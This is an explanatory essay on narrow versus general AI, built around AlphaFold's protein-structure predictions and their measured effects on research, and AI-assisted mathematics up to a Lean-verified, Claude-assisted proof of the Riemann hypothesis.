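Neither paper does much to weaken the case for human-relevant breadth. Majumdar does not dispute the practical value of broad competence. Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at anything important that people do, and can also do useful things that people can't. The first part of that definition requires breadth. Their proposed measure, how fast a system adapts to new tasks, is close to Chollet's, although they reject his definition as inconsistent because he admits that human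 intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Much of their objection is therefore to the word "general". An employer can still coherently ask whether one system can do most of the work in an office, as long as somebody lists the work.

Their case for specialisation is stronger on cost than on performance at unfamiliar tasks. Cognizant's small network did well for its cost on the first set of puzzles but fell far behind on the second, where the broad models did best. But a list of human abilities is a poor guide to which tasks are worth automating, because it leaves out valuable tasks that no person can do. For those tasks, a purpose-built system may be the better choice even if it can do nothing else.

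## Protein structures: AlphaFold as narrow AI with wide scientific use

DeepMind built AlphaFold to predict the shapes of proteins, a valuable task that no person can do unaided. A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but working out the shape by experiment takes months or years. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) puts the cost at around $100,000 or more per protein.

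Christian Anfinsen's work, which *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) traces to a 1973 article, showed that under the right conditions a protein's sequence contains the information it needs to fold. A computer should therefore be able to predict the shape from the sequence, but it can't do so by trying every possible shape. By a 1969 estimate, a small protein of 100 amino acids could take about 10⁴⁷ shapes. Testing them all at 10¹³ a second would take about 10³⁴ seconds, and the universe is less than 10¹⁸ seconds old.

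### Why the problem suited machine learning

Biologists have deposited protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, since the 1970s, and journals have required them to since the 1990s. By 2021 the archive covered around 100,000 different proteins. DeepMind needed this archive to train AlphaFold because a computer can't find out how real proteins fold by playing against itself, which is how AlphaZero produced its training games. In *Starting at Go*, Rothman (2023) describes AlphaFold as built on decades of experimental work.

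The field also had a blind contest, CASP, which began in 1994. Every two years the organisers collect structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. They give teams only the sequences, then compare the predictions with the laboratory structures. This largely removes the risk that a system has already seen the answers.

The organisers compute the main score, GDT, by laying the prediction over the real structure. They calculate the percentage of amino acids within one, two, four and eight ångströms of their true positions, and average the four percentages. (An ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre.) A prediction with 60%, 80%, 95% and 100% of its amino acids within those distances would score about 84. Assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equivalent in accuracy to a structure found by experiment.

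### How AlphaFold 2 works

AlphaFold 2, the version that succeeded, is a neural network that DeepMind designed specifically for proteins. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe the process, which runs roughly as follows:

1. **Related sequences.** The software searches databases of more than two billion sequences for evolutionary relatives of the protein and lines them up in a table. If two positions tend to change together across species, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one would spoil the fit unless the other changed too. The software also looks up known structures of similar proteins, but it can usually manage without them.
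2. **Attention between amino acids.** A second table has an entry for every pair of amino acids in the protein. The network updates both tables 48 times, using each to correct the other. It does this with attention, a method also used in language models, in which the network learns how much weight each item should give to every other. Some updates work on triangles. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so evidence about two pairs limits the third.
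3. **Structure output.** The network starts with all the amino acids at a single point, then moves and rotates each one separately. At this stage it may break the chain, which lets it adjust every part of the protein at once.
4. **Repetition.** The result goes back through the same network for further passes. For one easy protein in the contest, the network found the final shape within the first few layers. For a difficult one from the Covid-19 virus, it rearranged the structure several times and needed nearly all of them.
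5. **Confidence scores.** The network gives each amino acid a score from 0 to 100 that estimates how accurate its predicted position is. A biologist can then rely on one part of a prediction and ignore another.

DeepMind first trained the network on structures that were public by April 2018. It then used the network to predict the structures of about 350,000 proteins, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and experimental structures. The new network was given cropped or thinned-out versions of the inputs, so it couldn't simply reproduce the old one's predictions. This procedure improved accuracy considerably.

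### The 2020 contest and the database

Until 2016 the winning team's average GDT score in CASP rarely exceeded 40. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median backbone error, excluding the worst-fitting 5% of each protein, was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. John Moult, who founded the contest, said that "in some sense" the problem was solved.

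AlphaFold remained accurate on thousands of structures that laboratories published after the training cut-off, including many with no close relative in the training data. It can therefore generalise to unfamiliar proteins, though only within one kind of task.

In July 2021 DeepMind released AlphaFold's code and 365,000 predicted structures, including those of almost all human proteins. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, report that decades of experiments had covered only 17% of the amino acids in human proteins. A year later the free database held more than 200 million predictions. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins. Baker's group had come second in the 2020 contest, according to the review *Chemosensory Receptors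 in Vertebrates*.

### What AlphaFold leaves to biologists

Jumper and colleagues found that AlphaFold 2's accuracy drops substantially when it finds fewer than about 30 related sequences. It was also much weaker on proteins whose shape depends mostly on contact with other proteins. AlphaFold 3, from 2024, still predicts only molecular structures, but it extended the method to proteins combined with DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions. This helps with the second weakness and makes the system more useful for drug design.

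Proteins also move and change shape depending on what they are bound to, but AlphaFold 2 typically predicts one default shape. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experiments, which found that roughly 10% of the amino acids AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were in meaningfully wrong positions. A drug designer working on one small pocket in a protein will therefore want to check the prediction there.

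AlphaFold supplied an important clue in the biochemist Andrea Pauli's work on fertilisation, but people chose the question, discovered the egg protein involved and tested the resulting hypothesis. Her laboratory knew that this protein, called Bouncer, was essential for fertilisation in zebrafish, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold's predictions drew attention to Tmem81, a protein with no previously known role in reproduction, and led her team to suspect that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a group that recognises Bouncer. The team then confirmed this with further experiments.

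### Measured effects on research

Hill and Stein found almost no change in the number of structures that laboratories solved and deposited after July 2021 and up to early 2024, which suggests that AlphaFold did not simply replace experiments. Journals, including the most prestigious ones, continued to publish the results at a similar rate. Laboratories may have continued partly out of habit, since people who have spent a career learning to solve structures have reason to keep doing it.

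But the experimenters did change how they worked. The most common way to interpret X-ray data starts from the known structure of a similar protein, which is a problem when nobody has solved one. By the end of the study period, experimenters who used this method and reported their starting point began with an AlphaFold prediction for more than half of the proteins with no closely related experimental structure, and for about 10% of the others.

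Hill and Stein measured AlphaFold's effect on the rest of biology by comparing research on proteins whose structures were previously unsolved with research on those already solved, about which AlphaFold revealed little. They tracked papers on about 547,000 proteins from 2017 to 2024, leaving out papers about structure itself. Research on the two groups had grown at similar rates before AlphaFold. Afterwards, research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to the others, and by 35% to 40% in 2024 alone.

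This is good evidence that AlphaFold changed what biologists study, especially as papers on unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite it. It is weaker evidence that biologists discovered more in total, because the estimate compares two groups and would also rise if researchers moved from well-known proteins to obscure ones without doing any more work. Hill and Stein's paper had not been peer-reviewed when it appeared in April 2026.

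An earlier study by the Innovation Growth Lab (2025) covered 5 million papers, patents, clinical articles and protein structures, and linked AlphaFold 2 directly or indirectly to 550,000 publications. Google DeepMind (2025) promoted the study's more favourable results: researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more novel experimental structures, and clinical articles were twice as likely to cite work linked to it as typical work in structural biology. The Innovation Growth Lab called the impact on applied innovation "moderate and mixed" when it compared AlphaFold with other frontier developments in the field. DeepMind describes the analysis as independent, but the Innovation Growth Lab discloses that DeepMind commissioned and supported it.

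The 40% figure and Hill and Stein's flat total can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Energetic laboratories may have been quicker to adopt AlphaFold, and they would probably have submitted more structures without it. The 40% is the difference between users and non-users, so it doesn't measure how much of that difference AlphaFold caused.

### From a structure to a medicine

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein and change what it does. A structure helps with some of the work of finding one:

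| Step | What researchers must find out | What a predicted structure adds |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Whether the protein contributes to the disease, and whether changing its activity would help | Sometimes a clue; the proof comes from experiments on cells and animals |
| Finding and improving a molecule | What binds to the protein, and how to make it bind better | A way to screen candidates by computer and a guide to adjusting them |
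| Testing before human use | How the body absorbs and breaks down the drug, and whether it is toxic | Little |
| Clinical trials | Whether the drug is safe and works in patients | Nothing directly |

Even under favourable conditions, the HIV drug saquinavir took six years to go from protein structure to approval. In 1989, researchers experimentally determined the structure of a protein that they already knew the virus needed for replication. Chemists designed molecules to fit the protein's binding site, and US regulators approved saquinavir in 1995 after an accelerated review. A new drug usually takes 10 to 15 years.

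Hill and Stein looked for an effect of AlphaFold at the second step, where one might expect it first. They counted published tests of whether small molecules bind to particular proteins, and found no significant shift by 2024 towards proteins whose structures AlphaFold had newly revealed. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their tests private, so AlphaFold may have had an effect that does not appear in these data.

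Hill and Stein think the explanation is probably that nobody yet knows enough about what the proteins with newly revealed structures do. They doubt that biologists had already solved the structures that matter for medicine, because a US government programme estimates that drugs could act on as many as 4,500 proteins, and approved drugs target only about 15% of those. Basic research on how the newly revealed proteins relate to disease has increased, so drug development may follow, but for now it has to wait for this slower work by people.

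Companies have brought AI-designed drugs to trials by other routes. DSP-1181, which the British company Exscientia helped design for obsessive-compulsive disorder, entered human testing in 2020, but its developers dropped it after the first phase. Rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, has gone further. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target and to design the molecule. In a 71-patient trial published in 2025, lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres over 12 weeks at the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres on placebo. These results are encouraging, but each group had only 17 or 18 patients and the trial was mainly a test of safety.

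Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, succeeded in large final-stage trials that the Japanese company Takeda reported in December 2025. People often call it AI-designed, although its designers relied heavily on physics simulations. Work on both rentosertib and zasocitinib was well under way before DeepMind released its database, so neither drug shows what AlphaFold can do for medicine. Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind's parent company set up to build on AlphaFold, is a more direct test. In January 2025, Hassabis hoped to have its first drugs in trials by the end of that year, but the company later moved the target to the end of 2026.

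### One solved problem, or a model for the rest of science?

After the 2020 contest, Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, said of AlphaFold 2, "It will change everything." AlphaFold can't hold a conversation, yet it led to a Nobel Prize, so perhaps science can transform the world without general AI. A more cautious reading is that AlphaFold solved one valuable sub-problem and is far from transformative in Karnofsky's sense, which requires an effect on the scale of the industrial revolution.

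The evidence so far favours the cautious reading. AlphaFold did almost everything one could ask of a structure predictor, yet it has measurably shifted only basic research, with no clear effect on early drug development. Steps other than structure prediction still limit the speed of the whole process. Protein folding was also an unusually suitable problem. Few others have 50 years of standardised public data and a blind contest, and a theory of what causes Alzheimer's disease can't be scored by its distance from a known answer, as a predicted structure can.

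But a single narrow system shows little about what many could do together. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI in the form of "comprehensive AI services" could become as capable as any imagined superintelligence. Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a part, and some services would coordinate others. At an EA Global conference in 2018, he explained that "comprehensive" in this term corresponds to "general" in AGI.

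One of the services would be the development of new services. Drexler reasoned that AI research consists of tasks, and that if AI can gradually take over human tasks, it can take over these too. AI technology would then improve itself faster and faster, without any single system that rewrites its own code or pursues its own goals. Each service could still have broad knowledge. A translation system, for example, might need to know a lot about chemistry and history to translate well, even though it would only translate. In medicine, AlphaFold could be used alongside services that propose targets, predict toxicity and plan trials.

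The main reply is that somebody or something has to combine the services. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that services might replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before any single system could do everything, but he doubted that complex work divides neatly. While writing his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how to split that between an "understanding" service and an "essay-writing" one. If many services need the same abilities, it is also more efficient to build those abilities once. And a service that can combine all the others for any new task would itself need a broad understanding of the world, which would make it the kind of general system Drexler hoped to do without.

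The development of language models has since supported Ngo's view on shared abilities. Companies train one large model on a wide range of text and adapt it to many jobs, because training a separate model from scratch for each would waste a lot of money. Drexler's picture still partly fits, since the adapted versions can work as separate services and use specialised tools such as AlphaFold.

In drug discovery, combining evidence is hardest when choosing a target. Researchers have to weigh genetic studies, experiments on cells and animals, and the history of failed drugs, then decide which missing experiment is worth a year's work. A structure predictor can inform that decision, but a system would need much of the breadth that AlphaFold lacks to make it.

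## Mathematics: from olympiad problems to the Riemann hypothesis

Unlike a protein prediction, a mathematical proof needs no slow follow-up work in cells, animals or patients, and a correct proof stays correct. Between 2025 and the end of 2026, AI systems went from solving competition problems to helping prove the Riemann hypothesis, until then the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. The tasks in between differ in how much people had done before the system started. Somebody already knows the answer to an exam question, as with a quiz clue, but not to a research problem.

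### Olympiads and FrontierMath

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, sets six problems over two days and gives up to seven points for each written proof. In 2024 two Google DeepMind programs together scored 28 of the 42 points, a silver-medal score. One was AlphaProof, a theorem prover built on AlphaZero's principles. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and the programs took up to three days to solve some of them. A year later OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a language model had scored 35 points, enough for a gold medal, working from the problems in ordinary English and within the students' time limits. Both models solved five problems and failed on the sixth, which a few students solved.

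The olympiad's coordinators marked DeepMind's proofs, while OpenAI had three former medallists mark its model's work. An international jury had chosen the problems, knowing that each had a fairly short solution using school mathematics. Contestants could therefore narrow their search considerably.

FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, tests research-level mathematics. Professional mathematicians write the questions, and each has one definite answer, such as a very large number, that a program can check. The program checks only the answer, so a model can get full marks by guessing correctly from a pattern it hasn't proved. The number theorist Ken Ono led the team that wrote the number theory questions in May 2025. In an essay that appears in HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, he recalls his shock as an unreleased ChatGPT model worked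 through a calculation about elliptic curves, drawing on papers his father had written in the 1960s.

On Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and it then solved the one problem that no AI had solved. The two scores come from slightly different tests, because in June 2026 Epoch replaced the original 50 problems with a corrected set of 43, as part of an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong answers in the key had lowered the early scores a little, but not enough to explain a rise of more than 90 points. OpenAI paid for much of the benchmark and has had access to many of the problems, so results on the problems that Epoch withholds are more informative.

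### Open problems from Erdős's list

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom lists on a website. The open ones have no answer key, but it can be hard to tell whether someone has already solved them. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of the open problems. Bloom called this a dramatic misrepresentation, because the model had found solutions that other people had already published. "Open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution. Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it is closer to the retrieval Watson did on *Jeopardy!* than to proving something new.

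The first solid case came in January 2026, when the UCLA mathematician Terence Tao judged that AI had solved problem 728 more or less on its own. Enthusiasts had picked the problem from Bloom's list. GPT-5.2 found the argument, and a system from Harmonic wrote it out in Lean. Tao warned against reading too much into such results, because many of the problems had received little attention and so might not be hard.

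That caution applies less to the unit distance conjecture of 1946. Four points on a sheet of paper can form at most five pairs exactly one unit apart (two equilateral triangles that share a side). Erdős conjectured that as points are added, this maximum grows only slightly faster than the number of points. OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a language model had resolved the conjecture. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* counts this as the first time a language model settled a problem that was even somewhat famous.

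By September such announcements covered much of mathematics. According to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026), OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra had resolved or made "substantial progress" on decades-old problems in fields from high-dimensional geometry to cryptography. "Substantial progress" was the company's own assessment.

### The Navier–Stokes claim and the 722 manuscripts

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for the solution to each of seven problems. One concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The problem is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", with the speed somewhere in the fluid growing without limit in a finite time. The official problem statement allows a counterexample in which a smooth outside force pushes on the fluid.

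In 2026, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic were close to such a counterexample after working on it for a year with help from Claude and OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex. Alpöge did this work in a personal capacity. In September they posted papers showing that certain fluid equations can break down in finite time under a smooth force. The same day, OpenAI announced that its agents had resolved the forced version of the Navier–Stokes problem. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars, and that OpenAI says it took up the problem after hearing that rivals were near a solution.

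A dispute over credit followed. Buckmaster said that OpenAI had reached its answer by the route he and Alpöge were following. In *anaguma's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread with later entries, anaguma (2024) relays Buckmaster's account of asking OpenAI researchers on a call whether their model had been trained on, or had access to, the Codex sessions that held his drafts. Buckmaster also alleged that one of the researchers, Sébastien Bubeck, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because of Alpöge's employer. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*), and OpenAI denies any wrongdoing.

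The dispute affects what the result shows about the model, because finding a promising approach is often the hardest part of research. If the agents started from an approach that people had found, they did less of the work than the announcement suggested. Nobody outside OpenAI has established how much the agents started with.

Many people found OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof credible, but it had no formal recognition at the end of November. On 2 December, Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* summarised a BBC report that researchers still had less confidence in it than in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Buckmaster had announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on 20 November. If their result holds up, the mathematical question may be resolved before anyone determines who deserves credit for OpenAI's proof.

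On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the model behind its Navier–Stokes claim. Mathematicians call the release "The Drop", and Understanding AI puts the number of significant results at 706. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. A referee who spent a week on each manuscript would need nearly 14 years to review all 722. Ono mentions a statement in which Tao and other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned of rushed announcements, poor attribution and the loss of mathematical understanding.

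### What the Riemann hypothesis says

The Riemann zeta function starts from the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

At s = 2 this comes to about 1.645. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann extended the function to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part, and studied its zeros, the values of s at which the function equals zero. The zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on are easy to find. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly ½, so they lie on a single vertical line.

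The zeros matter because they determine how far the prime numbers stray from their average pattern. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the standard formula overestimates this count by 38,263. If the hypothesis is true, the error there cannot exceed about 1.1 million, and for primes below x the limit grows only slightly faster than the square root of x. Computers have checked more than ten trillion zeros and found all of them on the line, but there are infinitely many, and one exception would make the hypothesis false.

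### Claude's result of August 2026

Claude's first contribution came from a failed attempt at the Riemann hypothesis. According to Anthropic, Jarred Sumner, an employee who isn't a mathematician, asked an unreleased research version of Claude to "take a real stab" at it. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments. His later messages were mostly encouragement such as "keep going".

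According to Anthropic's log of the session, the instructions for each copy required a control case as a safeguard: a function resembling zeta for which the equivalent of the Riemann hypothesis is known to be false. Any argument that also "proved" the hypothesis for that function had to contain a mistake.

Claude improved a result related to the hypothesis, though it did not prove the hypothesis itself. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros lie on the line, and Claude raised this to 67.2%. Hugh Montgomery's 1973 techniques for studying the zeros assumed the hypothesis was true. Later authors removed that assumption, and Claude combined their work with a 2000 paper by Enrico Bombieri. Roughly, the argument builds a mathematical object in which zeros on the line contribute positive parts and zeros off the line negative ones, then uses averages to limit how many there can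 be of each. *More Than Two Thirds of the Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function* gives the figures as two thirds for the basic argument and 0.6725 for a refined one. Both match constants that earlier mathematicians had reached only by assuming the hypothesis.

A person chose the famous problem, and Claude found the smaller one it could solve. Two of Anthropic's mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, checked the argument, and two outside experts, Brian Conrey and Dan Goldston, examined the paper at short notice. Claude and a third Anthropic employee also produced a version in Lean, which let software check the proof.

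Going from 41.6% to 67.2% doesn't mean that two thirds of the work was done, because even a proof that the share approaches 100% would allow exceptions to the hypothesis. Scientific American stressed that AI had not solved the problem, and Anthropic said it didn't expect these techniques to lead to a proof of it.

### The proof of November 2026

On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Alpöge published a four-page note on his website. "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis," he wrote. The method also covered the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a wider family of functions. He released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of a paper. He said that a written version would exceed 250,000 pages, and newspapers repeated the figure until he explained three days later that it had been a joke and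 apologised.

Most of what is known about who did what comes from Alpöge, an employee of the company that sells Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, quotes Alpöge's note at length. Alpöge writes that the starting point was human work, Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar hypothesis in a simpler setting.

Stepanov's method counts the solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero repeated ten times, there can be at most 100 solutions. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros with derivatives, a tool from calculus, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Many people who wanted to extend the method to whole numbers had got stuck at this point.

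Alpöge says that he steered himself and Claude towards combining two ideas that worked in a simplified "toy" setting, and then found the matching real setting. A long chain of transformations called theta lifts replaced derivatives. His main example of Claude's contribution is the length of this chain. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude proposed √X steps, so a sum up to a million would need a thousand steps. Near the end, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me". He admits that he hasn't mastered some of the mathematics Claude used, and that his summary of those parts "might make zero sense".

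IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) describes the note's timeline, which runs from October to 16 November. The timeline's first entry, as thezvi reports, is a result on "Stepanov determinants" that OpenAI announced on 6 October, the day of The Drop. A rival company's AI therefore supplied one of the steps Alpöge lists.

Alpöge was also an unusually well-qualified partner. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that he won the prize for America's top young mathematics researcher and said after leaving Harvard in 2014 that his dream was to solve this problem. The article calls the collaboration "centaur science", in which people and machines make discoveries that neither could make alone. Simon and Newell had forecast that a computer would discover and prove an important theorem by 1967, but it took almost sixty years longer and a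 good deal of human help.

Alessandro Maria Masullo emerged as a human rival the same day. He had written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI and shown it to other mathematicians months earlier. He says it still has many problems.

### The four checks

Lean treats a theorem as a specification and a proof as a program that meets it. For instance, a proof that there is always a larger prime is roughly a program that takes any number and returns a bigger prime, with evidence that it is prime. A small part of Lean called the kernel checks the program, accepting a step only if it follows from a short list of logical rules. According to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean dates from 2013 and spares mathematicians much of the repeated checking by hand.

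Lean's kernel can accept code that doesn't prove the theorem it appears to prove. For example, someone could define "prime" so narrowly that a famous theorem becomes trivial. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* therefore lists conditions that any claimed proof must meet, including that it use only Lean's standard axioms (statements Lean accepts without proof). On 21 November 2026, the volunteers who maintain Lean and Mathlib reported four checks on Alpöge's code in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

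| What had to be true | What could have gone wrong | What the communities did |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis | The theorem is valid but says something else | Used the statement already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| The code compiles | Files are missing or broken | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
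| The code proves that statement | The library changes a definition, or its last theorem differs slightly | Put the statement in a separate file that depends only on Mathlib; two independent tools confirmed that the theorems match |
| The proof is valid | Lean has a bug, or hidden code tricks it | Ran several checkers, by different authors and in different programming languages, on an inert export that could not run any code |

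The variety of checkers matters because Lean has had bugs. Hindustan Times points out that a mistake in one version of the kernel is unlikely to occur in another written separately. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false theorem, provided set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound.

The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof, so first-day reports that it was unverified are out of date. The proof could be wrong only if all the checkers shared a flaw or number theorists had overlooked a mistake in a well-known definition. Few long proofs have evidence this good. The referees for Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, gave up after several years and said they were 99% certain. Ono's company, Axiom Math, found a problem in a published argument for a key theorem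 when it translated the classification of finite simple groups into Lean. Mathematicians had announced that classification in 1983 and filled a major gap in it in 2004.

### From a checked proof to an explained one

Mathematicians also want to know why the hypothesis is true, but only one of the 175,188 files in Alpöge's library contained any comments. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, describes a project in which volunteers mapped the code and found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of it. The rest builds the necessary tools, including whole theories that Lean's library lacked. Deleting unused code would have shortened the proof by at most about 8%.

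Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to help rewrite the proof in two versions, one of about 300,000 lines with notes for human readers and one of about 76,000 lines. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, while the shorter version takes one or two hours on an ordinary one. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo and Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran independent checks with good results.

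Rubinstein has also used three companies' AI systems to write an account for mathematicians. Its second version runs to 265 pages and leaves several intermediate results without a readable proof. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* summarises his 15-step outline. One central idea is to construct objects that are highly divisible but can't be very large. For example, a whole number divisible by 2⁵⁰ (about a thousand trillion) must be zero if it is smaller than 2⁵⁰ in size. The proof uses a similar conflict between divisibility and size to reach the exponent ½ in the hypothesis.

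Two other write-ups run to 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI wrote much of both, and by 1 December nobody had completed an independent human review of either. Axiom Math has announced an extension to further functions. Unlike the original proof of the hypothesis, its Lean proof takes three outside theorems as axioms, and somebody still has to confirm that these match the published versions.

Alex Kontorovich, who heads the mathematics department at Rutgers University, said that someone who reads a paper line by line should finish with a deep understanding of why the result is true. The computer is "way pickier than I am", he said, so its approval makes him nearly sure that he will be convinced too, but he first has to work through the proof himself. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields Medallist, was "super excited"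 but also found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI. He thought that no human yet fully understood it.

### The prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of the seven problems. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, is quoted in Forshaw's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (2026) as saying that it had not decided whether to pay Alpöge a million dollars.

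There is no decision yet partly because the rules were written in what Bridson called "a pre-AI era", on the assumption that whoever submits a proof found it. Alpöge has said that Claude did crucial parts of the proof, which he doesn't fully understand. The rules also require any solution to appear in a suitable publication, wait at least two years and win general acceptance among mathematicians, and no journal had published a readable proof by early December. The lack of a decision therefore doesn't indicate doubt about whether the proof is correct.

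### Why mathematics suits these systems

In mathematics, as in board games, a system's failed attempts do little harm. Claude's 650 bad ideas in August used only computing time, whereas 650 failed experiments on mice would have taken years. A wrong proof can also be caught quickly, especially once it is in Lean. Even the first 17-million-line version, which no person could have refereed, passed its checks within a day. Quick checking also helps in training, as it did with DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

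Even when proofs are easy to check, searching for them is expensive. Estimates in the BBC's report put AI companies' spending on these problems at tens of millions of dollars. Lean also can't determine whether a theorem is worth proving. For the famous conjectures, earlier mathematicians had already made that judgement and stated the goal exactly. Building a new theory is a less defined task. thezvi's *AI #197* mentions an OpenAI paper that may contain some new theory, but a dispute over what the paper should have cited makes it hard to tell how much was new.

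### Alexandr Wang's inference

Two days after the certification, *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) reported an argument by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 did very well on a hard American school competition. Wang says the hardest questions already demanded more intellectual ability than most engineers and business people need in their daily work. The models still weren't much use in offices, because they lacked specialist knowledge, context and practical skills. Two years of work on those weaknesses produced capable assistants for coding and other jobs. The Riemann hypothesis may be the most demanding problem people have ever devised. Wang concludes that the gaps in other fields "are no longer intelligence; they are domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation", and that AI will probably outperform the best people in nearly all of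 them.

Part of this is convincing. The proof draws on a wide range of number theory, and Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize the problem because a solution would need a new kind of mathematics or an unexpected connection between fields. As recently as October he had suggested that people and AI might solve it by 2050. It is now hard to argue that these models fail at office work because they can't reason well enough. Bridson has also said that nobody should underestimate their raw intellectual ability any longer.

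But Wang treats intelligence as a single scale with solving the Riemann hypothesis at the top, so that whoever can solve it can do everything below it. People once made the same inference from skill at chess. Claude can do far more kinds of tasks than a chess program, but its abilities are still uneven. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the toughest mathematical problems and still struggle to plan a wedding. One commentator, thezvi, similarly found a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, smarter than its predecessors but in many respects less useful.

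Yudkowsky drew a narrower conclusion from the same proof. He expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", and worries that this includes making better AI. His conclusion has the advantage of explaining Wang's own history, since coding, where progress has been fastest, is also a field in which a computer can test much of the work. That history is much weaker evidence about management or medicine, where a mistake may take years to show.

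Know-how also covers a lot. A chemist may know that a certain reaction fails in damp weather, and a hospital manager may know which consultant has to agree before anything changes. Much of this has never been written down, so someone would have to explain it to any system that couldn't find it out for itself. A system that could do that quickly, in any workplace, would have the ability that Chollet calls intelligence. Wang can treat know-how as separate, but he can't then assume that the rest of the problem is small.

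In August, Claude worked with a non-mathematician and got a partial result. In November, it worked with a specialist who had thought about the problem for years, and got the proof. This hints that the specialist's know-how mattered, but the comparison is loose because other things changed between the two attempts, including the published mathematics Claude could build on. Still, Alpöge's account credits him with choosing the approach, which is a clear example of know-how.

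Suppose developing a drug takes ten years, one of which is spent designing molecules and interpreting results. An AI that did this thinking instantly and perfectly would cut the total to nine years. It might save more time by choosing better experiments, so that fewer drugs fail late, but it would still have to wait for patients to get better or worse. In laboratory research, Wang's "experimentation" can be most of the work.

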